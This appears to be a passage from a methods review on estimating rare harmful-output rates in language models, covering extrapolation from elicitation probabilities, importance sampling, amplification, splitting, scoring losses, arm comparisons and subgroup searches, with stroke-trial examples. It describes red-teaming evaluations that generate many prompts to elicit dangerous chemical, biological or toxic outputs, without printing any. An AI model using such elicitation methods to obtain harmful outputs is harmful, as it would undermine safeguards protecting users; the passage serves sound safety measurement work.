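Two prompts that both produce a harmless output can have very different probabilities of producing a harmful one, such as one in 10,000 and one in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability, and use the highest values in a test set to forecast the highest value among many more prompts.

They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

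ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a probability of one half has a score of 0.37. The score has no upper limit, so a line can extend as far as necessary without predicting a probability above 1. Jones and colleagues then assume that the scores have a tail index of zero. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, this means that for high scores

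log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where the slope *a* is negative. The evaluator fits *a* and *b* by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one prompt in *n* should exceed:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the fitted line passes through the first two rows of this table. The other rows are forecasts.

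| One prompt in | Score above | Elicitation probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces −log p by a third. Sampling one output for each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly produce no failures, but the forecast for a million prompts is that the riskiest one will fail about 6.5% of the time.

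### How accurate the forecasts are

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model instead of thousands of samples. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. They compared the results with a log-normal fit, which assumes the scores follow a normal distribution and estimates its mean and standard deviation from all the test prompts.

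| Forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability: mean log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest elicitation probability: share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Share of prompts above a threshold: mean log error | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Probability of at least one failure: mean log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means a factor of 50. Even so, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000.

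A specific sentence is only a proxy for harm, because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 outputs per prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The mean log error for the highest probability was only 0.17. But 500 outputs can't measure a probability far below one in 500, so this version works only when the riskiest test prompts already fail fairly often.

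All the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion would have to extend the line to a million times as many prompts as were tested. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they did not test it because generating enough prompts for a comparison would cost too much.

### Curved tails and missing kinds of prompt

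*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast error into several parts. One is chance variation in the ten highest scores, which on average makes the forecast too high. The standard procedure assumes that a share 1/(*m* + 1) of prompts would score above the highest of *m* scores, but on a log scale the true share is usually smaller. The fitted line therefore rises too fast, which may be one reason Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

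Curvature also causes some of the error. The forecast is too low if the scores have a heavier tail than the line implies, and too high if the tail is lighter. Ten points are unlikely to reveal a curve that appears only among rarer prompts.

The test set may also lack an entire kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual format that makes the model fail half the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line describes only the other prompts. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about ten of them.

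These errors also occur with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one split of the prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast for a small Qwen model was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They propose fine-tuning models to make the forecasts more accurate, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks.

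The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but small differences in wording can greatly change the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% in the worst of the 25 versions.

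Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of τ or less, the probability that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both groups. The 70% therefore contained new wordings but almost no new requests. Without a fitted curve, the formula also can't predict an elicitation probability higher than the highest among the test prompts.

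### Importance sampling

The second approach estimates the elicitation probability of a single prompt. Let P(o) be the probability that the model produces output *o*, and let B(o) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is the sum of P(o) × B(o) over all possible outputs. Now take an altered sampler, usually a modified version of the model, that produces output *o* with probability Q(o). Multiplying and dividing by Q(o) changes nothing:

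p = Σ P(o) × B(o) = Σ Q(o) × [P(o) / Q(o)] × B(o).

The last expression is the average of [P(o) / Q(o)] × B(o) over outputs from the altered sampler. The evaluator can therefore draw *k* outputs from the altered sampler, give each one the weight w(o) = P(o) / Q(o), and calculate

p̂ = [w(o₁) × B(o₁) + … + w(oₖ) × B(oₖ)] / k.

This is importance sampling. A failure that the altered sampler produces 5,000 times as often as the original model counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered sampler can produce every failure that the original model can. For a language model, P(o) is the product of the probabilities of the output's successive tokens, so the evaluator needs those probabilities from both samplers.

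Suppose a model can fail in two ways, A and B, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. The table compares two altered samplers that each fail half the time.

| | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, original model | 0.00002 | 0.00008 |
| Probability, first sampler | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Weight, first sampler | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Probability, second sampler | 0.4999 | 0.0001 |
| Weight, second sampler | 0.00004 | 0.8 |

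In 1,000 outputs, the first sampler produces about 500 failures, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate, and its standard error is about 3% of that rate. Direct sampling would need ten million outputs for the same precision.

The second sampler rarely produces form B, although B accounts for 80% of the original model's failures. In 90% of batches of 1,000 outputs, B never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00002, one fifth of the true rate. If B appears once, that output adds 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.0008, and the estimate rises to 0.00082, about eight times the true rate. These errors average out over many batches, but an evaluator normally has only one.

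A low effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares) is a common warning sign. When form B appears once, the batch contains about 500 failures but has an effective sample size of about 1, because one weight dominates. When B is absent, the effective sample size is about 500 and the calculated standard error is about 3%, as with the first sampler. The effective sample size can therefore reveal a dominant weight, but not that the most important failures are missing.

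Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests for which they had drawn 10,000 random outputs from each of five open models. Importance sampling gave similar estimates of each request's elicitation probability with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The comparison between the methods covers only requests for which direct sampling found a harmful answer. This excludes about 26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, although importance sampling is most needed for the rarest failures. Direct estimates are also unreliable for failures that direct sampling can barely detect. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 enters the comparison only if sampling finds a harmful answer, and its direct estimate is then at least one in 10,000, which is at least ten times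 too high. Some of the remaining disagreement between the methods may therefore come from errors in the direct estimates.

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights. Developers and testers of open models have this access, but outside evaluators who see only a commercial model's outputs do not. Importance sampling also counts the grader's false alarms as failures.

### Amplification and extrapolation

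Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, estimates how often a fine-tuned model fails by combining an altered sampler with extrapolation. It uses a series of samplers with a setting α, where α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 gives the model before fine-tuning. Failures usually become more common as α rises. After a scan that needs no grading, ALE selects a setting α* at which failures are frequent but their rate has not started to level off. The evaluator then grades one batch of outputs at α*.

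The batch provides the failure rate P(α*) and the slope *s*, which is how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. One setting is enough for both, because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs. Differentiating its logarithm gives

s = average of d log p_α(o) / dα among the failures at α*,

where p_α(o) is the probability of output *o* at setting α. The evaluator can calculate this derivative for each failure from the token probabilities. The estimated rate at another setting β is

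P̂(β) = P̂(α*) × exp((β − α*) × s).

For example, suppose 10% of outputs fail at α* = 4 and the slope is 1.5. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × exp(−6), or about 0.025%, for the original model and 0.1 × exp(−7.5), or about 0.0055%, for the fine-tuned model. An error of 0.2 in the slope changes the fine-tuned model's estimate by a factor of 2.7 over the five units. If there is curvature and the true slope changes by 0.1 per unit, the estimate is off by a factor of 3.5.

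Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with large direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Each batch contained 1,024 graded outputs. All the tests used short pieces of code and versions of one model, Qwen3-8B. Each direct count had to include at least five failures, so the method is untested on failures too rare for direct counting to find.

The researchers also applied importance sampling to the same batches. On single-line tasks, where failures take one main form, importance sampling and ALE's extrapolation had nearly the same typical error. Importance sampling was more accurate when they used graded outputs to choose the sampler, but this required about four times as many graded outputs. On complete functions, where failures take several forms, its estimates were sometimes far off. In one case, none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the failures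 from the altered sampler, and importance sampling gave a rate that was too low by a factor of 77, while ALE's extrapolation was 31% too high. In another case, extrapolation was too low by a factor of eight and importance sampling by a factor of 24.

For the model versions in that second case, all the failures in the direct counts came from code that used a safe loading function but did not handle an error. The altered samplers mostly produced unsafe loading instead, and rarely this error-handling failure. The benchmark counted both as security failures.

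An importance-sampling estimate can depend almost entirely on a single output. In a separate experiment, researchers raised the sampling setting and recalculated the estimates. At two units above α*, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts. At three units, the typical error was only 33%, but one estimate was 283 times too low. One output had accounted for 99.1% of that estimate at the lower setting, and it did not appear at the higher one.

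### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting methods break one rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in 10,000 is the product of four probabilities of one in ten. If an evaluator can define intermediate stages on the way to a failure, the probability is

p = Pr(stage 1) × Pr(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × Pr(failure, given the last stage).

The evaluator starts with many samples, keeps those that reach the first stage, makes new samples from them, and repeats this for each later stage. With four stages and 1,000 independent samples at each, the standard error is about 19% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 outputs to be as precise. In practice, splitting is less efficient because new samples made from the same original resemble each other.

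*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to text as the model writes it. The method pauses generation every few tokens and groups the partial outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies outputs in some groups and drops some in others, keeping each group's total weight the same.

Suppose 100 partial outputs start with a weight of 0.01 each. At the first pause, four look dangerous and 96 look harmless. The method generates 50 continuations from each group and divides the group's total weight equally among them. Each continuation in the dangerous group therefore has a weight of 0.04 / 50, or 0.0008, and each in the harmless group has a weight of 0.96 / 50, or 0.0192. If five continuations from the dangerous group and none from the harmless group end in failure, the estimated failure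 rate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%.

The original model writes every token, so the evaluator doesn't need an altered sampler. The estimate is correct on average however the outputs are grouped, but poor grouping increases its variance. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of grouping on a small story-writing model, in 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. A toxic ending had a probability of about one in 80,000. The best version grouped outputs by the model's internal activations early in each story and by a toxicity score later. It was about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many outputs. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was worse than direct sampling, and random grouping was worse still.

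Even the best version is too noisy for a single run. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0020%, compared with a true rate of about 0.0012%. By our calculation, direct sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of 0.0029%. The two methods with altered samplers that Liu and colleagues tested, including Angell and colleagues' method, varied more than this. The reference rate comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million, so its 95% interval runs from roughly half the stated rate to nearly twice it. Average errors of 1% to 5% against that reference are therefore weak evidence of which version is most accurate.

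On larger models, the benefit of Weighted Ensemble seems to depend on how rare the failure is. For a request that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully 0.25% of the time, its estimates varied less than half as much as estimates from direct sampling would. For two requests with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, it was no more precise than direct sampling. Each comparison is based on only five runs.

Weighted Ensemble has another advantage if the definition of failure changes after the evaluation. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted as failures. Reused samples from the altered samplers, which had concentrated on the original failures, gave estimates about 60% too low. Estimates from most versions of Weighted Ensemble were within about 2% of the reference.

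Splitting can also search across prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies it to twelve models using only their outputs. The method generates prompts by a fixed random procedure and looks for those that cause extremely long or repetitive answers, and it can use as few as 200 queries. The resulting probabilities are meant as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often users would see the behavior.

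### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

Ordinary measures of accuracy work badly for rare failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compare several alternatives. If *q* is the true rate and *p* the estimate, the Itakura–Saito loss is

q/p − log(q/p) − 1.

It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu replace it with a family of losses that stay finite:

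∫ (t − q) / (t + η)ᵅ dt, from t = q to t = p.

Here η is a small constant, and α (unrelated to the α in ALE) controls the balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. Values of α above 1.5 penalize underestimates more. With α = 2 and η = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

The table gives each loss for a true rate of one in a million. In the last column, α = 2 and η is a thousandth of the true rate.

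| Estimate | Squared error (× 10⁻¹²) | Squared log error | Itakura–Saito | Finite version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too low | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Ten times too high | 81 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 993 |

Under squared error, an estimate of zero scores far better than one that is ten times too high, so an estimator that always returned zero would look excellent. Squared log error penalizes tenfold overestimates and underestimates equally, but it is undefined for an estimate of zero. This is a problem when evaluating importance sampling and splitting, which both return zero when they find no failures.

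The best method can depend on the loss used to score the estimates. Parulekar and Liu compared a splitting method that works on a model's internal activations with an older method. They tested both on three small models, with one, two and four layers, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were roughly equal, splitting did better on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

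Preferring overestimates makes sense when a developer must decide whether one model is safe enough to release, but not when comparing arms. Overestimating the control arm's failure rate makes an intervention look more effective than it is, as does underestimating the treated arm's rate.

### Comparing two arms

For rare failures, a convenient measure of an intervention's effect is R, the treated rate divided by the control rate. If direct sampling finds *a* failures in the treated arm and *b* in the control arm, from equal numbers of outputs, an approximate 95% interval runs from R̂ / f to R̂ × f, where R̂ = a/b and

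f = exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)).

With 30 failures against 10, the ratio is 3 and the interval is 1.5 to 6.1. The formula fails when either count is zero. An exact method uses the fact that, when failures are rare, each one falls in the treated arm with probability R / (1 + R), where R is the true ratio. For five failures against none, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for the ratio is 0.92 and there is no upper limit, so the result is compatible with no effect.

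For rates estimated by importance sampling or splitting, the evaluator can replace 1/a and 1/b with the squared relative standard errors of the two estimates, if those errors are small and the estimates are independent. With a relative standard error of 20% in each arm, an estimated ratio of 3 has an interval of 1.7 to 5.2.

This interval covers only the random variation visible in the sample. If each estimate could also be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of nine. An error that multiplies both rates by the same amount cancels out in the ratio, but one that differs between arms cannot be distinguished from an effect of the intervention.

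Suppose the control and treated arms both have a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 outputs, but the intervention changes the form of the failures. The altered sampler reproduces the forms behind 90% of the control failures and only 30% of the treated ones. The estimates will usually be about 0.009% and 0.003%, so the intervention will appear to cut the failure rate to a third even though the true rates are equal. Increasing the sample size narrows the interval around this wrong ratio until the sample is large enough to include the missing forms.

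The results of Reichherzer and colleagues include a real example of unequal errors. Direct counts for an earlier and a later version of one fine-tuned model gave failure rates of 0.39% and 0.012%, about a 32-fold reduction. ALE's extrapolation overestimated the first rate by a factor of 5.0 and the second by a factor of 1.3, implying a reduction of about 125-fold. Importance sampling overestimated the first by a factor of 1.3 but underestimated the second by a factor of 77, implying a reduction of about 3,300-fold. Both methods correctly showed that the failure rate fell, but importance sampling overstated the reduction about a hundredfold.

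ALE is also limited as a test of whether fine-tuning reduced failures at all. It gives estimates for the original and fine-tuned models only if the slope s is positive. The two settings are one unit apart, so the ratio of the original model's estimated rate to the fine-tuned model's is always exp(s), which is above 1 when s is positive. So whenever ALE gives both rates from one batch, the fine-tuned model appears safer. A developer who wants to test whether fine-tuning helped needs a method that could also show that it made failures more frequent.

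Extrapolation across prompts has also performed modestly in direct comparisons. Jones and colleagues used it to predict which of two language models would write the more dangerous prompt within a fixed budget. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. Halving the highest elicitation probability would be far too small an effect for this method to detect reliably.

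Evaluators can reduce some of these errors by using the same outputs for both arms. They can draw half the batch from each arm's altered sampler, treat the whole batch as coming from the average of the two samplers' distributions, and calculate separate weights for the treated and control models. Any form of failure that either sampler produces often then contributes to both estimates, though forms that neither produces are still missing.

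Evaluators can also run the whole procedure on two control models trained with different random seeds. If the estimated ratio is often as far from 1 as it was for the intervention, the apparent effect could come from the estimator or from ordinary differences between training runs. This check can't detect an error that arises only because the intervention changes how the model fails. To detect that, evaluators need to count a related but more common failure directly in both arms. If that failure occurs once in 1,000 outputs, 20,000 outputs per arm would give about 20 failures in each, enough to show whether the estimator gets the ratio roughly right.

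## Searching for the affected subgroup

The 2% of affected cases in the running example might have something in common, such as a question about medication doses. An evaluator who knew this would need only about four medication prompts per arm. Affected cases score around 5 and the same kind of case in the control arm scores around 0, so the two sets of scores would almost never overlap, and a permutation test would give a p-value just under 3%. Even if prompts were drawn at random from all topics, about 280 per arm would usually include enough medication prompts, while a comparison of averages would need 1,950. In practice, evaluators often notice such a group only after seeing the results, and a group that stands out in one set of results can easily arise by chance.

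### A subgroup named in advance

Suppose a new training method raises the failure rate on coding prompts by 5 percentage points (p = 0.03) and on all other prompts by 4 points (p = 0.08). *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against inferring from such results that only one group is harmed, because a significant result in one group and not in the other does not show that the effects differ. An interaction test compares the two effects directly. If each has a standard error of 2.3 points, the difference between them is 1 point with a standard error of 3.3 (p = 0.76).

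The number of cases an interaction test needs depends on the pattern of effects. If the intervention affects only a known tenth of prompts, an interaction test needs about 11% more cases than a test within that tenth alone, while a test of the overall average needs ten times as many as the test within that tenth. But if the intervention affects every prompt, and its effect is three times as large in one half of the prompts as in the other, the interaction test needs four times as many cases as the overall test.

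Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. If an intervention doubles a failure rate from 1% to 2% in one group and from 10% to 20% in another, the effects differ in percentage points but are the same as ratios. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the data.

An evaluator who wants to test both the whole set of prompts and one subgroup can divide the 5% error allowance between them. Suppose the overall test gets 4% and the subgroup test gets 1%. If the overall test had 80% power at 5%, its power falls only to 77%. The subgroup test needs about 49% more cases to reach 80% power than it would at 5%.

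This division is slightly wasteful because the two tests share data, so their errors tend to coincide. *Robustness of testing procedures for confirmatory subpopulation analyses* compared several methods in simulated trials of 80 patients. A correction that ignored the correlation between tests always had the lowest power. Testing several subgroups still had much more power than a single test of all patients when the treatment worked in 20% or 50% of them, and about the same power when it worked in 80%.

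### Rosenblum's procedure

In one situation, researchers can add a subgroup test without reducing the power of the overall test. If prompts are divided into two groups and an intervention raises the average severity across all prompts, it must raise the average in at least one group. *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests for Simultaneously Detecting a Treatment Effect* (Rosenblum, 2013) uses this logic to construct procedures for two groups defined in advance, with normally distributed outcomes. These procedures have the highest possible power to detect both an overall effect and an effect in at least one group at the same time, and they lose no power to detect the overall effect.

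A simple example, worked out here, shows how this can happen. Suppose two groups of equal size have z-scores of 2.0 and 0.7. The overall z-score is (2.0 + 0.7) / √2 = 1.91, which passes the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.64. A Bonferroni correction for three tests, one overall and one for each group, would raise the threshold to 2.13, and none of the results would pass. An alternative rule runs the overall test at the full 5% and, if it is significant, also names the group with the higher z-score. If neither group got worse, this rule gives a false positive at most 5% of the time. If only one group got worse, it names the wrong one at most 4.2% of the time, because an effect strong enough to make the overall test significant also tends to give the affected group the higher z-score. At a one-sided level of 2.5%, the rule would name the wrong group up to 2.7% of the time, slightly above the limit,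 so it would need some adjustment. Rosenblum relied on intensive computation for the proofs.

The guarantee is of little use for a rare effect because it applies only when the overall test is significant, and an effect on 2% of prompts is usually too rare to make it so. To search for a small subgroup when the average has not moved, an evaluator has to set aside part of the error allowance for that search.

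### The clomethiazole trials

The Clomethiazole Acute Stroke Study tested a sedative that doctors hoped would protect the brain after a stroke. Its main outcome was whether patients could manage basic daily activities, defined as a score of at least 60 on a standard index. Overall, 56.1% of the clomethiazole patients and 54.8% of the placebo patients reached that score (p = 0.649). Among patients with total anterior circulation syndrome, the most severe type of stroke, the figures were 40.8% and 29.8% (p = 0.008). *Adaptive Multicenter Designs for Continuous Response Clinical Trials* (Rukina, 2018) uses the trial as an example of how an average can hide an effect in a subgroup, and proposes tests that need no subgroup labels.

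About 40% of the patients had this syndrome. If the share was the same in both arms, about 66% of the remaining patients must have reached the target on clomethiazole and 72% on placebo. The drug would then have raised the share reaching the target by 11 points among patients with the syndrome and lowered it by about 5 points among the others. An interaction test on these percentages gives a p-value of about 0.002. Bath, Howard and Hacke (2025), in *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, report 0.038 for the same comparison, presumably because they used a different model or outcome.

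A p-value of 0.008 is weaker evidence when researchers have examined more groups. It is fairly strong evidence if they chose a single group in advance, but if they tested ten independent groups, chance alone would produce a p-value that low in at least one of them about 8% of the time. Bath and colleagues could not establish how many subgroups the clomethiazole researchers had tested.

They recommend running a follow-up trial only if the researchers defined the subgroup before the analysis and tested few other subgroups. The interaction and the effect within the subgroup should both be significant, and there should be a plausible biological reason for the treatment to work only in that group. The clomethiazole result met some of these conditions. The researchers had planned to examine severity, using a standard stroke scale, and that interaction was significant (p = 0.030). But the researchers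 then switched to the syndrome, which they had not planned to use, and nobody had a good explanation for why the drug would help severe patients and harm milder ones.

A second trial tested the idea on 1,198 patients with major strokes, 96% of whom had the syndrome. *Clomethiazole Acute Stroke Study in ischemic stroke (CLASS-I)* (2002) reports that 42% reached the target on clomethiazole and 46% on placebo (p = 0.11). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse on clomethiazole to 2 points better, which rules out the 11-point benefit. A trial of this size would have detected a benefit that large about 97% of the time.

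The success rate on clomethiazole was 41% in the first trial and 42% in the second, while the placebo rate rose from 30% to 46%. So the original result may have come partly from a placebo group that did unusually badly, although differences between the patients in the two trials could also explain the change.

Other stroke treatments have followed the same course. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means fewer poor outcomes with the treatment.

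| Treatment | Promising subgroup | Interaction p-value | Odds ratio in subgroup | Follow-up trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clomethiazole | Severe stroke | 0.030 | 0.62 | 1.23 (0.95 to 1.61) |
| Surgery for brain hemorrhage | Bleeding near the surface | 0.020 | 0.69 | 0.86 (0.62 to 1.20) |
| Glyceryl trinitrate | Treated within six hours | 0.031 | 0.51 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |
| Nerinetide | No clot-dissolving drug | 0.033 | 0.85 | Poor outcomes: 54.6% against 54.3% |

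The last three of these original trials examined between 11 and 15 subgroups each. If a treatment has no effect, twelve independent interaction tests will produce at least one p-value below 0.05 in 46% of trials. The Bonferroni threshold for twelve tests is 0.0042, and none of the interactions in the table comes close to it.

Bath and colleagues know of no stroke treatment for which an individual follow-up trial confirmed a subgroup finding from a neutral trial. They chose their examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often such findings fail in general. The surgery result may still be partly right, because a later trial of a less invasive operation also found a benefit mainly in bleeding near the surface. Some methodologists would not test subgroups in a neutral trial, since a positive finding is so likely to be chance. Others defend the practice as a source of hypotheses, provided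 a new trial tests them.

### Searching many splits

An evaluator with no particular group in mind can make the search part of the test, as in Kim and colleagues' search over rank tests. Before looking at the results, the evaluator lists the groups to examine, such as every topic and every language. The test statistic is the largest z-score among these groups for the difference between the arms. The evaluator then reshuffles the arm labels many times, keeping each prompt's features and score together, and repeats the whole search after each reshuffle.

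Reshuffling automatically accounts for overlap between groups. A significant result shows that the intervention had some effect, but not that the group with the largest z-score differs from the others, because an effect on every prompt would also raise that z-score. To test whether the intervention affected one group differently, an evaluator has to search over interactions between the intervention and group membership instead.

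The number of cases needed for the search grows slowly with the number of groups. We calculated the figures below using Bonferroni thresholds, which reshuffling can improve on when groups overlap.

| Groups searched | z-score needed | Cases needed, relative to one named group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 3.48 | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 3.1 times |

Five yes-or-no features, such as whether a prompt is in English or gives the model access to tools, combine to define 32 groups, many of them small. *A Powerful Approach to the Study of Moderate Effect Modification* (2017) avoids this by splitting the data on one feature at a time. With five features, this gives ten groups plus the whole dataset, so the method performs 11 tests, at least six of which use half the data or more. It then sets the threshold from the joint distribution of all 11 test statistics.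 But an effect limited to one combination of features, such as long prompts in Thai with tool access, is diluted in every group the method tests.

Small groups also limit how low a p-value can go. Suppose the prompts in the running example fall into 50 equally common topics, and the affected 2% make up one of them. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. A permutation test on six prompts per arm cannot give a p-value below 0.002, but one on seven can reach 0.0006. With seven prompts per topic, or 350 per arm, the search would almost always find the affected topic. Counting scores above 3 requires 460 cases per arm, but that test works however the affected cases are distributed. If they were spread evenly over all 50 topics, the topic search would have little chance of finding anything.

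A search also exaggerates the effects it finds. If a group's true effect is 2.8 standard errors, its observed effect will pass the threshold of 3.48 only about 25% of the time. When it does, it averages about 4.1 standard errors, nearly 50% larger than the true effect. Evaluators should therefore expect even a real effect to shrink when they test the group again.

### Finding the group in one half and testing it in the other

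A permutation test requires the evaluator to repeat the search exactly on every reshuffled dataset, which is impossible if a person found the group by reading transcripts. Sample splitting gives the correct false-positive rate for any kind of search. The evaluator divides the prompts at random, explores one half freely, writes down a definition of the most suspicious group, and tests that group once on the other half at the usual 5% level.

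Splitting the data reduces power in two ways, because the search may choose the wrong group and the test then has only half the data. For 100 separate groups of equal size, one of them affected, we estimate that splitting requires about 3.3 times as many cases as a test of one named group. The permutation search requires 2.4 times as many. Splitting is therefore the weaker choice when the evaluator can list the groups in advance.

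Adaptive splitting, a recent refinement for groups defined in advance, is meant to waste fewer cases. The evaluator first hides which arm every case belongs to, then reveals the arm for a few cases from each group. The evaluator fits a model to the revealed cases from all groups, which predicts the effect from a case's features, and uses it to help choose which cases to reveal next. When the model is good enough, the evaluator runs a permutation test in each group on the cases that are still hidden, using the model to make the test more sensitive. The test stays valid because the evaluator chose the cases without using their hidden arms, which are still random if the intervention does nothing. Revealed cases can't be used in the test, so the method is better than an even split only if the model can learn the pattern from a small share of the data.

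Unlike most medical researchers, AI evaluators can easily generate new data. They can search the whole first dataset for a suspicious kind of prompt, then write new prompts of that kind to test the suspicion. Pope and colleagues likewise tested each suspected difference on new answers in their search for side effects.

The new data must come from the population the claim covers. If an evaluator finds that a safeguard fails on 12 prompts about medication, sampling new responses to those prompts can confirm only that it fails on them. To make a claim about medication questions in general, the evaluator needs new medication questions, preferably written by someone who has not seen the original 12.

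### Bias in small subgroups

Evaluators sometimes have a small randomized experiment and a much larger set of ordinary usage records. The records may cover rare groups that the experiment barely includes, but they can mislead if, for example, cautious users are more likely to turn on a safeguard. *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for this problem in medicine. The test checks whether the effects estimated from the two sources differ by more than a chosen tolerance in any group of patients, without needing a list of groups.

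Suppose half the cases in the experiment are treated. To compute a signal for each case, the test doubles the outcome, flips its sign if the case was untreated, and subtracts the effect that the observational data predict for a case with those features. The average signal in any group is the gap between the experimental and observational estimates. A small neural network then adjusts the predicted effects, within the tolerance, to make the gaps as small as possible. The test then multiplies the signals of pairs of similar cases. If a gap remains in some group, signals there tend to have the same sign, so the products average above zero. The highest tolerance that the test still rejects gives a lower bound on the largest bias.

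In an experiment with records of 64,000 retail customers, the researchers added an artificial bias of 60 to one group. Their lower bound stayed close to 60 even when the group made up only about 14% of the observational data, while a test of the average difference lost much of its power. That 14% is still seven times the affected share in the running example. The test can also overstate the bias if the adjustment is too simple, as it did when the researchers replaced the neural network with a linear function.

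De Bartolomeis and colleagues also applied the subgroup test to studies of hormone therapy after menopause. A bias of 0.32 would have been enough to account for the apparent benefit for younger women. The lower bound on the bias was 0.25 from the subgroup test and 0.11 from the test of averages. Both are below 0.32, so both tests supported keeping the observational result. The researchers acknowledge that this example does not show that a subgroup test was necessary, because nobody knows of a biased subgroup in those data.

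### Groups of prompts, models and training runs

Topic, language and prompt length make valid subgroups because they are fixed before the model answers. Answer length is not a valid basis for grouping because the intervention can change it. If the intervention makes the model write more, the long answers in the two arms come from different kinds of prompts, and comparing them can show a difference that the intervention did not cause. Grouping by whether the model used a tool has the same problem. Grouping by whether a tool was available is valid, and the evaluator can even assign availability at random.

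Prompt length also needs a cutoff between short and long, and moving it after seeing the results is a hidden search over cutoffs. In a trial of the stroke drug piracetam, researchers planned to compare patients treated before and after six hours. They found no benefit in patients treated within six hours, but a promising though nonsignificant one in those treated within seven. Bath and colleagues report that the follow-up trial used the seven-hour limit and was stopped early because success looked unlikely, and that its results were never published. An evaluator searching for the best cutoff can include every candidate cutoff in the permutation test.

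Model families are harder to test because each contains few independent units. With three treated and three untreated models from one family, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is again 10%, and correcting for a search over several families makes significance even harder to reach.

A training seed is only a label for random choices, so it can't be used to predict which future runs will fail, and there is no subgroup to look for among them. If the fourth of ten runs turns out badly, sampling new outputs from that model can confirm that it is worse than the others. To learn about future runs, the developer can only train more models and estimate how often a bad run occurs.

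## Designing an evaluation around the failure of concern

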